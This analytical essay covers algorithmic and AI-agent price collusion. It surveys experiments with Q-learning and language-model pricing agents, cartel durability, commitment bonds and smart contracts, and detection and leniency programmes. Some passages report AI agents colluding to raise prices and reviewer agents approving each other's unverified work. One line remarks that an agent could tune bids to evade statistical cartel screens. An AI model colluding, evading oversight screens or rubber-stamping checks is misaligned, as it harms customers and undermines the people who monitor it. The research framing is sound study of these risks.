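A pricing algorithm can be a commitment even without a deposit if its owner can't replace it quickly. In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) analyses firms that commit to algorithms for a while, can learn each other's algorithms over time and occasionally get a chance to revise their own. He concludes that, within certain parameter ranges, such algorithms "inevitably" lead to collusion.

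An example from Salcedo's slides shows why. Two firms can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 2 a day if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Firm 1's algorithm copies firm 2's price almost immediately, and firm 1 replaces the algorithm before the second day with probability m. If firm 2 charges the low price on both days, it earns 1 on the first day. On the second, it earns 1 if the algorithm is still there and at most 3 if it is not, so its expected total is at most 2 + 2m. If firm 2 charges the high price on both days, it earns 2 on the first day and 2 on the second unless firm 1 replaces its algorithm, so its expected total is at least 4 − 2m. The high price is therefore better whenever m is below one half. Firm 1 has led firm 2 to raise its price without any agreement, by using an algorithm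 that it probably won't change overnight.

*Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) extends this reasoning to a long series of revisions. In its simplest model, each seller chooses one of four algorithms: always charge the competitive price, always charge the monopoly price, copy the rival, or do the opposite of the rival. Suppose seller A always charges the competitive price. Seller B loses nothing by copying A, since both prices stay competitive for now. When A can next revise its algorithm, it knows that B will follow a price increase within moments, so it switches to copying too, starting at the monopoly price. B matches that price, and both sellers keep charging it.

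In an ordinary repeated game, patient firms can either collude or compete forever. Lamba and Zhuk find that permanent competition is not an equilibrium in their model. For two standard types of profit function, the monopoly price is the only lasting outcome. When the sellers can choose among more prices, both always earn more than they would by competing, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more.

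This result depends on strong assumptions: there are two sellers, each can work out the other's algorithm at almost no cost, and their strategies ignore history that no longer affects the market. When Lamba and Zhuk allow strategies that depend on the past, they find many more equilibria, including some with conflict. A firm that wants its rival to count on it to react slowly may also have to prevent managers from overriding the algorithm.

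### High prices without coded threats

An algorithm that copies a rival's price cuts contains a simple threat. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) show in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices can also arise without code that punishes rivals, so banning such code might not prevent them. In their model, one seller first commits to a "no-regret" learning algorithm, which in the long run earns on average at least as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. Businesses might choose such an algorithm for ordinary reasons. The second seller then looks for the most profitable way to price against it, and may limit itself to drawing prices at random from a fixed distribution, so its prices can't respond to anything the first seller does.

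Suppose that production costs nothing, buyers will pay up to $100 and the cheaper seller makes the sale. For each sale, the second seller draws a random price of at least $37, with the odds set so that the chance of drawing more than any given price is $37 divided by that price. The learner makes 74% of the sales if it charges $50 and 37% if it charges just under $100, so it earns about $37 per customer either way. By drawing $100 slightly more often, the second seller can make just under $100 the learner's most profitable price, and the learner stays there. The second seller makes the other 63% of the sales at an average price of about $58, so it also earns about $37 per customer. Buyers pay about $74 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to zero. Numerical results in the paper also suggest an average price of at least 74% of the monopoly price.

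Neither seller is making a mistake. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the learner uses a stricter type of no-regret algorithm, the second seller can draw its prices from a fixed distribution such that neither seller would gain by switching to any other algorithm. The learner's behaviour still acts as something like a threat, because it would learn to charge less if the second seller lowered its prices permanently. But its code contains no instruction to punish, and the same learning would be useful against a rival that was simply competing.

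The result depends on one seller adapting to an algorithm the other has already committed to. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that if both sellers use certain common no-regret algorithms, prices in the simple market become competitive. An inspector who approved the first seller's algorithm without looking at the second's could not know which outcome would follow.

### What ends real cartels

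Only six of the 81 cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's 2010 study ended mainly because of cheating, so bonds might not make cartels last much longer. Many of the others put up with some cheating for years. All 81 were international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Almost 80% ended when the authorities intervened, and about a sixth fell apart before that.

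Levenstein and Suslow's earlier review includes detailed case studies of 19 industries. Entry by new firms ended just over a third of the cartels, bargaining problems ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than one in ten. Some older surveys attribute as many as 59% of breakdowns to internal conflict, but they count cheating and disagreement together.

These figures suggest that a bond would add little to the life of a typical known cartel, but they leave out cartels that never formed because the firms expected one another to cheat, and they may miss short-lived cartels that the authorities didn't detect. So bonds could do more to create cartels in markets that have none, such as those with secret prices or one-off deals, than to prolong existing ones.

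A bond could also help hold a cartel together when a member is in financial trouble. In the 2010 study, cartels were much more likely to break up if a member's income no longer covered its interest payments. Such a firm has a low discount factor because it needs money now and cares little about future profits. General interest rates made no difference in that study, but *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) finds that price-fixing conspiracies prosecuted in the United States were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. A large enough deposit deters cheating even by a firm that doesn't care about future profits. But a firm that is short of cash is also the least able to put down a deposit, and will be eager to get it back.

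### Disputes over shares

Cartel members often disagree about how much each may sell. In the insulated-pipe cartel, a producer called Løgstør refused the terms proposed by the industry leader, ABB, and prices in major markets then fell by 20%. The members kept meeting, but for some time only in groups of two or three. A member of a cartel in laminated tubes went to the American authorities because it wanted to sell in the United States, which the cartel's agreement did not allow.

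About a third of the cartels in the 2010 study had a scheme for compensating members whose sales fell short. The vitamin A producers, for example, expected a firm ahead of its quota to slow its sales. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such schemes were less likely to fall apart on their own, while those that punished members were more likely to. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that the schemes also reflect trust and cohesion, so the schemes may not explain the whole difference.

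A smart contract could make these payments automatically from each firm's deposit. This would help when sales differ from the quotas by chance, since nobody would have to ask for compensation or wait for it. But it would not help a firm that has just built a new factory and therefore considers its quota unfair. A binding quota might also make the first negotiation harder, because a firm that expects to be bound by its quota for years has more reason to hold out for a larger share.

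### Newcomers

A cartel's high prices attract firms that are not bound by its agreement. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members abandoned it in 1994. A cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, had little effect on prices because Monsanto, a large producer, refused to join.

A bond can make it harder for cartel members to respond to a new competitor. Suppose Alder and Birch have locked themselves into their price floor for a year, with $15,000 each at risk every week, when a third maker, Cedar, starts selling similar bicycles at $900. The shops would buy about 110 bicycles a week at that price. If all three firms charged $900 and shared the sales equally, each would earn $11,000 a week, less than the $15,000 that Alder and Birch would each forfeit. They could add an exception for competition from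 outsiders, but then either of them could set up a supposed outsider to escape the floor. They could also use one-week contracts and let them lapse when a competitor appeared, but then neither firm would be bound for more than a week at a time.

In the 2010 study, 36% of cartels tried to keep newcomers out by methods such as buying up competitors, refusing to license technology or starting price wars. Cartel members could use contracts to share the cost of these efforts. But newcomers can use commitment devices too. In Cong and He's model, buyers can't tell an honest newcomer from a fraud, so without smart contracts no newcomer enters the market. A smart contract lets an honest newcomer promise compensation if it fails to deliver, which a fraud could not afford to offer. Smart contracts thus make both collusion and entry easier, and Cong and He find that consumers can end up better or worse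 off.

### Changing demand and rigid code

A boom makes cheating more tempting. Suppose demand in the earlier two-firm example doubles for one period, so that C is 100 and D is 200, and then returns to normal. Without a bond, the firms need a discount factor of at least two thirds instead of one half. The bond of 50, which was enough on its own in a normal period, works during the boom only if the discount factor is at least one half, and firms that will not interact again would need a bond of 100. A cartel can respond by raising the bond or lowering its price during the boom, but only if its members recognise the boom in time and agree on what to do.

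Cartels that last tend to be good at adapting their agreements. American sugar refiners met every week to adjust theirs to new conditions and close loopholes that members had found. A cartel in specialty graphite once ordered an emergency price increase of 5–10% in some countries because exchange rates had moved. Members lose this flexibility under a smart contract unless they can vote to change it, and voting brings back the bargaining that the code was supposed to replace. Programmers can prepare for some events. Schrepel, for example, discusses smart contracts that expel a cheating member or manage a firm's own exit from the cartel. But programmers can't foresee every new product or change in costs.

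AI agents might reduce this problem by renegotiating the contract whenever conditions change and immediately binding themselves to the new terms. That would combine the flexibility of a weekly meeting with the security of a deposit, at least when the agents can agree. But a firm that wants to grow would still be in conflict with one that wants to keep its share, however quickly their agents can exchange offers.

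## How far AI agents collude without binding promises

In many simulated markets, AI agents charge well above the competitive price without being able to make binding promises. Such promises would add little if the agents already deterred one another from cutting prices, but most experiments don't test for this, and those that do rarely find punishment strong enough to sustain a cartel.

### High prices and enforced collusion

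Most of the experiments use some version of the same market. Two sellers each have costs of $1 per unit and sell similar but not identical products, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers. The competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price alone, is $1.47. If the sellers maximised their joint profit, as a monopolist would, they would charge $1.92.

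Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) put Q-learning programs in this market. A Q-learning program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation, and learns by trial and error which to choose. The programs saw each other's past prices but could not communicate. They learned to charge above the competitive price, and when the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other punished the cut before returning to the high price.

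Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced these programs with GPT-4, a language model. They told each agent to maximise its long-run profit and let it see past prices and keep notes, but not send messages. Prices soon rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that wording also affected prices with the model DeepSeek-V3.1, though prices stayed further from the monopoly level.

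The evidence that GPT-4 punished price cuts was indirect. Each agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, and the agents' notes mentioned the danger of price wars. But if Birch cuts its price, Alder usually earns most by cutting its own a little, even if the cut is not meant to punish Birch. An agent may also charge a high price because it misjudges the market or applies a fixed rule.

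If rivals already punish price cuts, a bond mostly duplicates that punishment. If they don't, high prices last only until one seller discovers that undercutting pays, and a bond could stop that seller from cutting its price.

### Forcing an agent to undercut

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment by copying a running market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period. Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and one is forced down to $1.63 in the copy. If its rival drops to $1.63 in the copy but stays at $1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the whole cut. The two markets use the same random numbers, so any other difference between them is small. In this market, a seller that only maximises its current profit matches between 29% and 44% of a cut. A response therefore counts as punishment only if it exceeds that range and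 the cut is unprofitable.

A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned different pricing strategies depending on the rival it was trained against. Against copies of itself, it learned to charge about 50 cents above its costs, close to the competitive price, whatever its rival did. Against a rival that copied the model's last price, it learned to keep its price high. Against a rival that often undercut it, it learned to match the cuts.

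Tran and Yu then paired agents from the last two groups with copies of themselves. Both kinds of pair charged about $2 and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. An agent that had learned only to keep its price high ignored a 10% price cut by the other seller, so the cut was profitable. An agent that had learned to match cuts matched the full 10%, and the seller that made the cut lost money. An observer who saw only prices and profits could not have told the two kinds of pair apart.

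Even the matching agents held prices up only weakly. They sustained a high price and made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them. The model did not learn in any run to start the price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival. It tried one between 5 and 23 times per run, out of roughly 40,000 chances.

Of nine language models that set prices without such training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, matching a 10% cut in full. But it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some of the other models also wrote about them but did not retaliate. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) also argues that reading a pricing agent's written reasoning does not reliably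 detect collusion.

### High prices that nobody can punish

Prices can rise even when punishment is impossible. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) registered their hypotheses and analysis before running an experiment with Q-learning agents. Each agent also had a small language model attached, which had almost no influence on the price. They randomly varied whether an agent kept the same rival or repeatedly got a new one from a group of four, whether it saw its rival's prices, and whether it could send short messages. None of the agents could make a binding promise.

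Keeping the same rival raised average profits by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit (95% confidence interval: 20% to 35%). The effect was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. Messages can't explain the increase, because in the runs the researchers checked, the agents sent the same sentence whatever happened in the market.

In half of the runs, agents could not see their rival's prices and so could not respond to a price cut. Agents with a permanent rival still settled at an average of $1.66, compared with $1.58 for those that changed rivals. In 80% of the tests on permanent pairs with hidden prices, a cut would have immediately raised the agent's profit without drawing a response from its rival.

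One possible explanation is that two learners who keep meeting learn from the same events. When one tries a high price, the other earns more at whatever price it is charging, and both may come to overvalue the prices they were using. Arslan and colleagues predicted what would remove this effect, and about half of their predictions were correct. When agents could see their rival's prices, keeping the same rival no longer had a clear effect by the end of training, so in that setting it may largely affect how quickly prices rise. The test of whether these agents learned to punish was inconclusive, partly because it had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers cared about.

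Arslan and colleagues also tested untrained language models. Two Qwen2.5 models earned much more with a permanent rival when the instructions left out the rival's price, while models from two other families showed no difference. A bond would probably matter most for agents like the Q-learners with hidden prices, whose high prices would not last against a rival that looked for profitable price cuts.

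### When sellers differ

Identical sellers are the easiest case for collusion, since each can expect the others to reason as it does. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers differ. Their agents used a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and could neither send messages nor make binding commitments. Two agents that saw all past prices and were told to value future profits settled at an average of $1.80, 22% above the competitive price. The average fell to 10% above the competitive price when one agent cared only about the current period, and to 7% above it when one could not see the other's prices.

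Prices never settled when a language model was paired with a Q-learning program. They ended 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning. Pairing language models of different sizes had little effect on the price. A model with 14 billion parameters and the one with 32 billion still reached a price 21% above the competitive level, but they took 458 rounds on average instead of 195.

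Keppo and colleagues also tested markets with more sellers, and report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measured each percentage against the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The table instead uses the competitive and monopoly prices for each number of sellers, calculated from the market's demand formula.

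| Sellers | Competitive price | Agents' price | Monopoly price | Agents' price above competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.80 | $1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $1.63 | $2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $1.51 | $2.10 | 15% |

With three sellers, the agents charged exactly the monopoly price. With four, the price was 42% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and with five it was 26% of the way. Prices with five sellers never settled, so the last row shows the lowest price in the final round. Adding sellers beyond three therefore weakened collusion, but customers of five sellers still paid noticeably more than the competitive price.

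The results for another model, GPT-5-mini, are also less reassuring. Two patient agents charged $2.31, above the monopoly price of $1.92. Making one agent impatient lowered the average price to $2.00, and hiding one agent's prices from the other lowered it to $2.09, but both are still above the monopoly price. Such prices hurt customers without maximising the sellers' profits, so they look more like a mistake than a well-run cartel.

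Firms may also buy their agents from different AI companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, placed cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a market with four sellers. The agents saw all prices but could not communicate or make binding promises. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, with 200 periods per run, and measured profits as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

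With four copies of the same model as sellers, Anthropic's Claude captured 79% of that gap, Google's Gemini 72%, and the DeepSeek model 24%. OpenAI's GPT agents earned less than the competitive profit because their average price, $2.62, was so high that many customers bought nothing. Four of the 20 Gemini markets stayed at $3.00, the price at which every Gemini agent had happened to start. Each seller in those markets earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described the result in their notes as stable cooperation.

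Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92% of the gap, more than either model did alone. With one agent from each company, the share was only 2%, and half the markets ended near the competitive price. Lee also reports that another experiment, *Institutional AI* (2026), found about as much collusion between models from different companies as between copies of the same model. So a policy of using different models might lower prices in one market and raise them in another.

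Lee's sellers rarely defended the high prices. After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its price only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. When two Gemini agents faced two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged an average of $1.85 and DeepSeek $1.79. Gemini had pushed prices up, but DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less. A binding price floor would let Gemini keep its price high without losing customers to DeepSeek, though DeepSeek would have little reason to accept a floor that made their prices equal.

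### When sellers can talk

Sellers who can talk can propose a price instead of discovering it through trial and error. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which five buyers and five sellers could change their offers in each of 30 rounds. Each unit was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. The agents saw the current offers, and in some sessions sellers could also message one another. The agents could not sign binding agreements.

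Sellers using GPT-4.1 showed more signs of coordination and asked for higher prices when they could send messages. The average sale price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, though the confidence intervals overlap. But total profit was lower with messages, about $451 compared with $613, because sellers asking for higher prices did not always find buyers.

The researchers then warned the agents that an overseer was monitoring the messages and that colluding sellers would lose their licences. The average price fell to $86.24. When they instead added a message from a chief executive threatening to shut down agents with poor profit margins, the average price rose to $96.26. With both messages, it was $96.16, so the warning made almost no difference when agents were also under pressure from their own firm.

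Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, halfway between the two valuations, as the competitive price. But with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would clear the market, so a price above $90 might reflect hard bargaining instead of collusion. Language models may also be poor traders, since *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that they ended up further from the competitive outcome than human traders did in this type of market.

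The AI company Anthropic reports faster coordination in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). It placed three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost in a market where each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One had written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

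Anthropic gives no competitive price for comparison and doesn't report whether the agents punished undercutting. Sellers of identical goods may match prices whether they compete or collude. The agreement on minimum prices is stronger evidence of collusion, but nothing made the agents keep to it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic also describes, agents that could communicate all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

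Agents that could talk didn't punish each other in Tran and Yu's experiments either. The researchers allowed messages only in a separate asset-trading market, where about four in five messages from one model proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and the agents didn't respond when the researchers forced one of them to trade more aggressively. A bond could help such agents, because they already propose cooperation but do nothing to enforce it.

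### Habits that outlast their reward

Agents may keep cooperating after their original reason to do so is gone. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that check each other's programming work. They had a rule to approve work only after reading the complete record of how the other agent had done it. The record was too long for the short messages they could exchange, but approving good work earned a reward, and many pairs learned to approve each other's work without the full record. Cahyono saved their histories at that point and tested what would make them stop.

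After the agents learned that the reward had ended, pairs still approved unverified work in 56%, 100% or 97% of rounds, depending on the model. Erasing both agents' memory stopped this in every case. When Cahyono replaced one agent and kept the reward, the pair often went back to approving unverified work, even if the new agent used a different model.

This is collusion in the wider sense that Hammond and colleagues use, not a price cartel. Each agent could earn a reward by approving the other's work, so neither had much temptation to cheat, and the experiment doesn't test distrust between them. Cahyono also tried two market settings, but new agents there didn't start out competing, so Cahyono couldn't tell persistent collusion from ordinary inertia. The results still suggest that firms might need to erase their agents' memory, as well as cancel a contract, to end a cartel.

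### From simulated markets to real ones

Simulations let researchers hide a price, replace a seller or force a price cut while keeping everything else the same. They can therefore show that a particular design causes high prices in a particular market, but not how often real firms use that design or how real customers would respond.

These markets also leave out much of what ends real cartels. Demand and costs usually stay fixed, and no new firm can enter. Sellers don't have to agree on discounts, product changes or market shares. An AI agent that keeps one price high for 200 periods has therefore done only a small part of what a real cartel has to do.

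These results may not hold for more capable agents. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as its settings allowed, and Tran and Yu trained models with no more than 4 billion parameters. More capable agents might find profitable price cuts that these agents missed, which would lower prices, or learn to punish such cuts, which would keep prices high.

Some evidence comes from real markets, mostly about older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which profit margins in local markets with two stations rose after both adopted such software, but not when only one did. This fits the idea that the algorithms soften competition. But regulators can't tell from margins alone whether a station would have punished its rival for cutting prices. Tran and Yu's test requires a copy of the market, so regulators would have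 to run a firm's pricing agent in a simulation or compare its reactions across similar markets.

Firms may adopt language models for pricing whether or not they expect the models to collude. In the simulated markets of *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), sellers using language models earned higher profits than those using standard learning algorithms.

### An experiment with binding promises

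The table shows what sellers could do in the main market experiments, and whether researchers tested how sellers reacted when a rival was forced to change its behaviour. None of the sellers could make binding promises.

| Experiment | Could sellers talk? | Could they see rivals' prices? | Forced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fish and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
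| Agrawal and colleagues | In some sessions | Yes | No |
| Keppo and colleagues | No | Yes, with one exception | No |
| Anthropic | In some sessions | Yes | None reported |
| Arslan and colleagues | In half the runs | In half the runs | Yes |
| Tran and Yu, pricing market | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lee | No | Yes | No |

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to give rival sellers enforceable contracts or let them read each other's pricing code. The closest work uses other settings. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lets language models write contracts in a bargaining task, and *CoopEval* (2026) compares ways to sustain cooperation in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs that read one another in two-player games. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to represent collusion,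 without simulating a market.

Lee's market with four sellers would be a good place to start, because collusion there ranges from almost none to nearly complete. Researchers could compare sellers that can't communicate, sellers that can only send messages, sellers that can also sign contracts, and sellers that submit pricing programs for the others to read. In the contract version, any seller could propose a contract with a minimum price and a deposit, and it would bind only the sellers who accepted. If all four charge the monopoly price, a seller can gain at most about 15 cents per potential customer in one period by undercutting the others. A deposit of 20 cents per potential customer, lost as soon as the seller undercuts, should therefore be enough to deter undercutting.

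The deposit's size should vary, because AI agents may not respond to it as theory predicts. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) used deposits for the opposite purpose, making agents lose money if they colluded. Larger deposits generally reduced collusion, but with one DeepSeek model, collusion returned at very high deposits and reached 53%.

A contract could also raise prices just by giving sellers a number to settle on. To measure that effect, the researchers should let some sellers sign the same contract without putting down a deposit. Any further rise in prices among sellers who did put one down would come from the binding promise itself. The forced price cut would also need a different interpretation, because a seller could lose its deposit even if its rivals did nothing. The researchers should check whether the cut is still profitable after that loss.

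The experiment would be most informative in markets where agents now struggle to collude, such as those with impatient sellers, hidden prices or a different model for each firm. If contracts raised prices there close to the monopoly level and messages alone did not, binding promises would be creating cartels that the agents could not otherwise sustain. If prices barely changed, the obstacle might be agreeing on terms rather than trusting one another. The sellers should also be able to offer deposits as a guarantee of punctual delivery, so that the experiment shows whether they use binding promises to serve customers when they can't use them to fix prices.

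## How cartels are found and why their members confess

Joining a cartel pays if the profit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. The US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, estimates that price fixers gain 10% of the selling price on average. The American Antitrust Institute (2014), a nonprofit that has called for higher fines, put the chance of getting caught at no more than 25%. Firms that fix the price of $100 million worth of goods would therefore gain $10 million, and with a 25% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million to outweigh that gain on average. If the chance were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million.

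Fines of that size can bankrupt a firm and leave customers with fewer sellers. The United States also sends individuals to prison. Daniel Glad leads criminal enforcement at the Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department. His speech on software and price fixing, *Old Crime, New Code* (2026), points out that shareholders pay a company's fine, while managers have to serve their prison sentences themselves. The Division opened nearly 100 criminal investigations in fiscal year 2025, according to Sidley's *New U.S. DOJ Antitrust Leadership Signals More Criminal Prosecutions* (2026). These penalties deter a firm only if it thinks it might be caught.

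### How authorities find cartels

Many investigations begin when a cartel member confesses, an employee reports the firm, or a customer or competitor complains. Customers can see that prices are high but seldom know why, so insiders usually have better evidence. Chassang and Ortner mention the cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, as a case that depended on an insider coming forward. In January 2026, the Antitrust Division announced its first whistleblower reward, $1 million for information that led to charges of bid rigging in online auctions of used vehicles.

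Public buyers can learn to recognise rigged bids. Glad reports that a US task force has trained more than 47,000 federal agents and compliance professionals to do so, and that its cases have produced more than 85 convictions. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) describes a case from Oklahoma, where a jury convicted an erosion control company and two of its employees in August. They and their competitors had divided road contracts by region, then bid deliberately high or not at all.

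Raids can produce the emails and files that a complaint lacks, but investigators need a reason to suspect a firm before they search its offices. In the third quarter of 2026, investigators raided Japan's four largest brewers. The British competition authority for the first time penalised individuals for concealing evidence during an inspection.

Authorities can also look for cartels with statistical screens. A structural screen picks out markets where collusion is easy, for example because there are few sellers and their products are alike. A behavioural screen looks for suspicious prices or bids. Suppose five builders bid for a road. If they compete, their bids might be $9.6, $9.8, $10.1, $10.3 and $10.7 million. If they have chosen the winner in advance, the winner might bid $10.0 million and the others between $10.9 and $11.1 million. The others bid high enough to be sure of losing, and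 their bids are close together because those builders didn't work out a real price. A screen can search thousands of past auctions for a large gap between the lowest bid and a close group of higher ones.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews research that combines screens with machine learning. Some of the resulting programs detect a cartel even when only some of the bidders belong to it, and programs trained on one country's cases have worked in others.

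A screen can justify opening a case but rarely provides enough evidence to decide it. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Chassang and Ortner cite the lawsuit that followed as a successful use of a two-step approach, in which plaintiffs first use data to persuade a court to hear the case and can then demand private documents and question witnesses.

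The second step matters because a screen can flag more competitive markets than cartels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 markets contain a cartel, and that a screen flags 80% of the cartels but also 10% of the competitive markets. It will flag 40 cartels and 95 competitive markets, so about seven in ten flagged markets will be competitive. Firms that know how a screen works can also avoid its warning signs. An AI agent could test its bids against published screens before submitting them, and vary them enough to look competitive.

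In 2019, Competition Policy International published an article on whether screens could replace leniency programmes. It described authorities as depending almost exclusively on these programmes. Glad still credits the US leniency programme with detecting more international cartels than any other criminal enforcement tool.

### The race to confess

The US leniency programme took its modern form in 1993. An application usually begins when a company's lawyers find signs of price fixing and call the Antitrust Division to ask for a marker, which holds the company's place in the queue. They need to name the industry and describe the suspected conduct, but they don't need all the facts yet. If no other cartel member has called first, the company gets a limited time, often 30 days, to interview employees and search its files.

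Before the marker expires, the company must report what it has found and admit its part. It must also show that it came forward promptly, keep cooperating against the other members, and try to compensate the victims. In return, the Division does not prosecute the company or, as a rule, its cooperating employees. Only one company per cartel gets this protection. The second can plead guilty and cooperate in the hope of a smaller fine. If the first fails to complete its application, the next in line can take its place.

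Customers can still sue a cartel member that confesses. But a US company that wins leniency and also helps the victims pays only for the harm from its own sales. Each of the other members remains liable for three times the harm the whole cartel caused.

The European Commission fines companies but can't imprison anyone. Since February 2002, as Marx and Zhou explain in a study of mergers between cartel members, the Commission's leniency programme has guaranteed immunity to the first member to confess. Under the present rules, that company must provide enough evidence for the Commission to carry out a targeted raid or prove the infringement. The Commission may grant it a marker, and decides case by case how long the marker lasts. Later applicants can get a reduction if their evidence adds significantly to what the Commission already has. The first of them saves 30–50% of its fine, the next 20–30%,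 and any others up to 20%. Since 2008, companies that admit liability and accept a shorter procedure have been able to save another 10%, whether or not they applied for leniency.

These discounts are common. FREE Policy Briefs, a series from a network of economics institutes, reports that 52% of convicted cartel members in the EU received leniency and that the average reduction was 45%.

### The trucks cartel

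In 2016, the Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating the prices of medium and heavy trucks and the way they charged customers for the cost of meeting emission rules. Idowu and colleagues recount that MAN had revealed the cartel and received full immunity, which saved it a fine of around €1.2 billion. Leniency reductions for other members depended on when they came forward and how much they contributed. Volvo/Renault received 40%, Daimler 30% and Iveco 10%, while DAF received no leniency.

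MAN's immunity shows how much a confession can be worth, but the case gives less reason to think that leniency deters cartels. The cartel began in 1997, a year after the EU introduced its leniency programme, and ran until 2011. Those 14 years are well above the 8.1-year average in Levenstein and Suslow's study of 81 international cartels. For most of that time, any member could have escaped punishment by exposing the others, but none did. Immunity also did not protect MAN from truck buyers, who later sued it for damages.

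### When confessing pays

The earlier example of two firms that sell the same product shows how leniency changes the size of the bond a cartel needs. Each firm earns $50,000 if both keep the cartel price. A firm that undercuts the other earns $100,000, and both earn nothing if they compete. Suppose the firms meet only once, and the authority has a 10% chance of discovering the cartel and fining each firm $200,000.

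A firm that colludes can expect 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 30. One that undercuts its rival without confessing can expect 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80, because it can still be fined for having taken part in the agreement. If it undercuts and is the first to confess, it pays no fine and keeps the full 100.

| What the firm does | Expected profit | Bond on prices needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the price and stays silent | 30 | – |
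| Undercuts and stays silent | 80 | 50 |
| Undercuts and confesses first | 100 | 70 |
| Keeps the price and confesses first | 50 | No bond is large enough |

Leniency therefore raises the necessary bond from 50 to 70, which the firms can meet by putting down more money. A larger bond doesn't deter the firm in the last row of the table, which charges the agreed price and quietly confesses. It gets its deposit back because the bond covers only the promise to charge that price. It also escapes the fine, so it earns 50 instead of 30.

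The other firm then pays 200 and loses 150 overall. That prospect can deter a cartel even if the authority would never discover it without a confession. In that case, if each firm believes the other has a 25% chance of confessing, staying silent is worth 50 − 0.25 × 200 = 0, no more than competing. A bond on prices does not reduce this fear, because a partner can keep to the agreed prices and still confess.

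In repeated play, a firm that confesses also gives up its share of future cartel profits. If discovery ends the cartel for good, silence is worth 30/(1 − 0.9d), where d is the value today of a dollar in the next round. A quiet confession is worth 50, so silence is worth at least as much when d is 0.44 or more. Most healthy firms would therefore stay silent at a 10% risk per round, but even a very patient one would confess if the risk rose above about 20%. Leniency depends on something else to make members nervous, such as a complaint, a screen, or a raid in a related market. Leniency also tempts a firm that is about to leave the market, because it has no future profits to lose.

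### What a contract can't see

A contract can penalise only conduct that appears in its data. The shops' invoices show what Alder charged for a bicycle, but not whether its lawyers have called the authorities. It is therefore important to keep leniency applications secret, so that the contract cannot penalise a shop for applying.

The Commission's rules generally forbid applicants to reveal that they have applied until the Commission issues formal charges. An applicant must normally leave the cartel, but the Commission can let it keep acting like a member if leaving would warn the others of a raid. Applicants can also make their statements orally, mainly to keep documents away from plaintiffs in damages cases, but this also leaves less for a partner's software to find.

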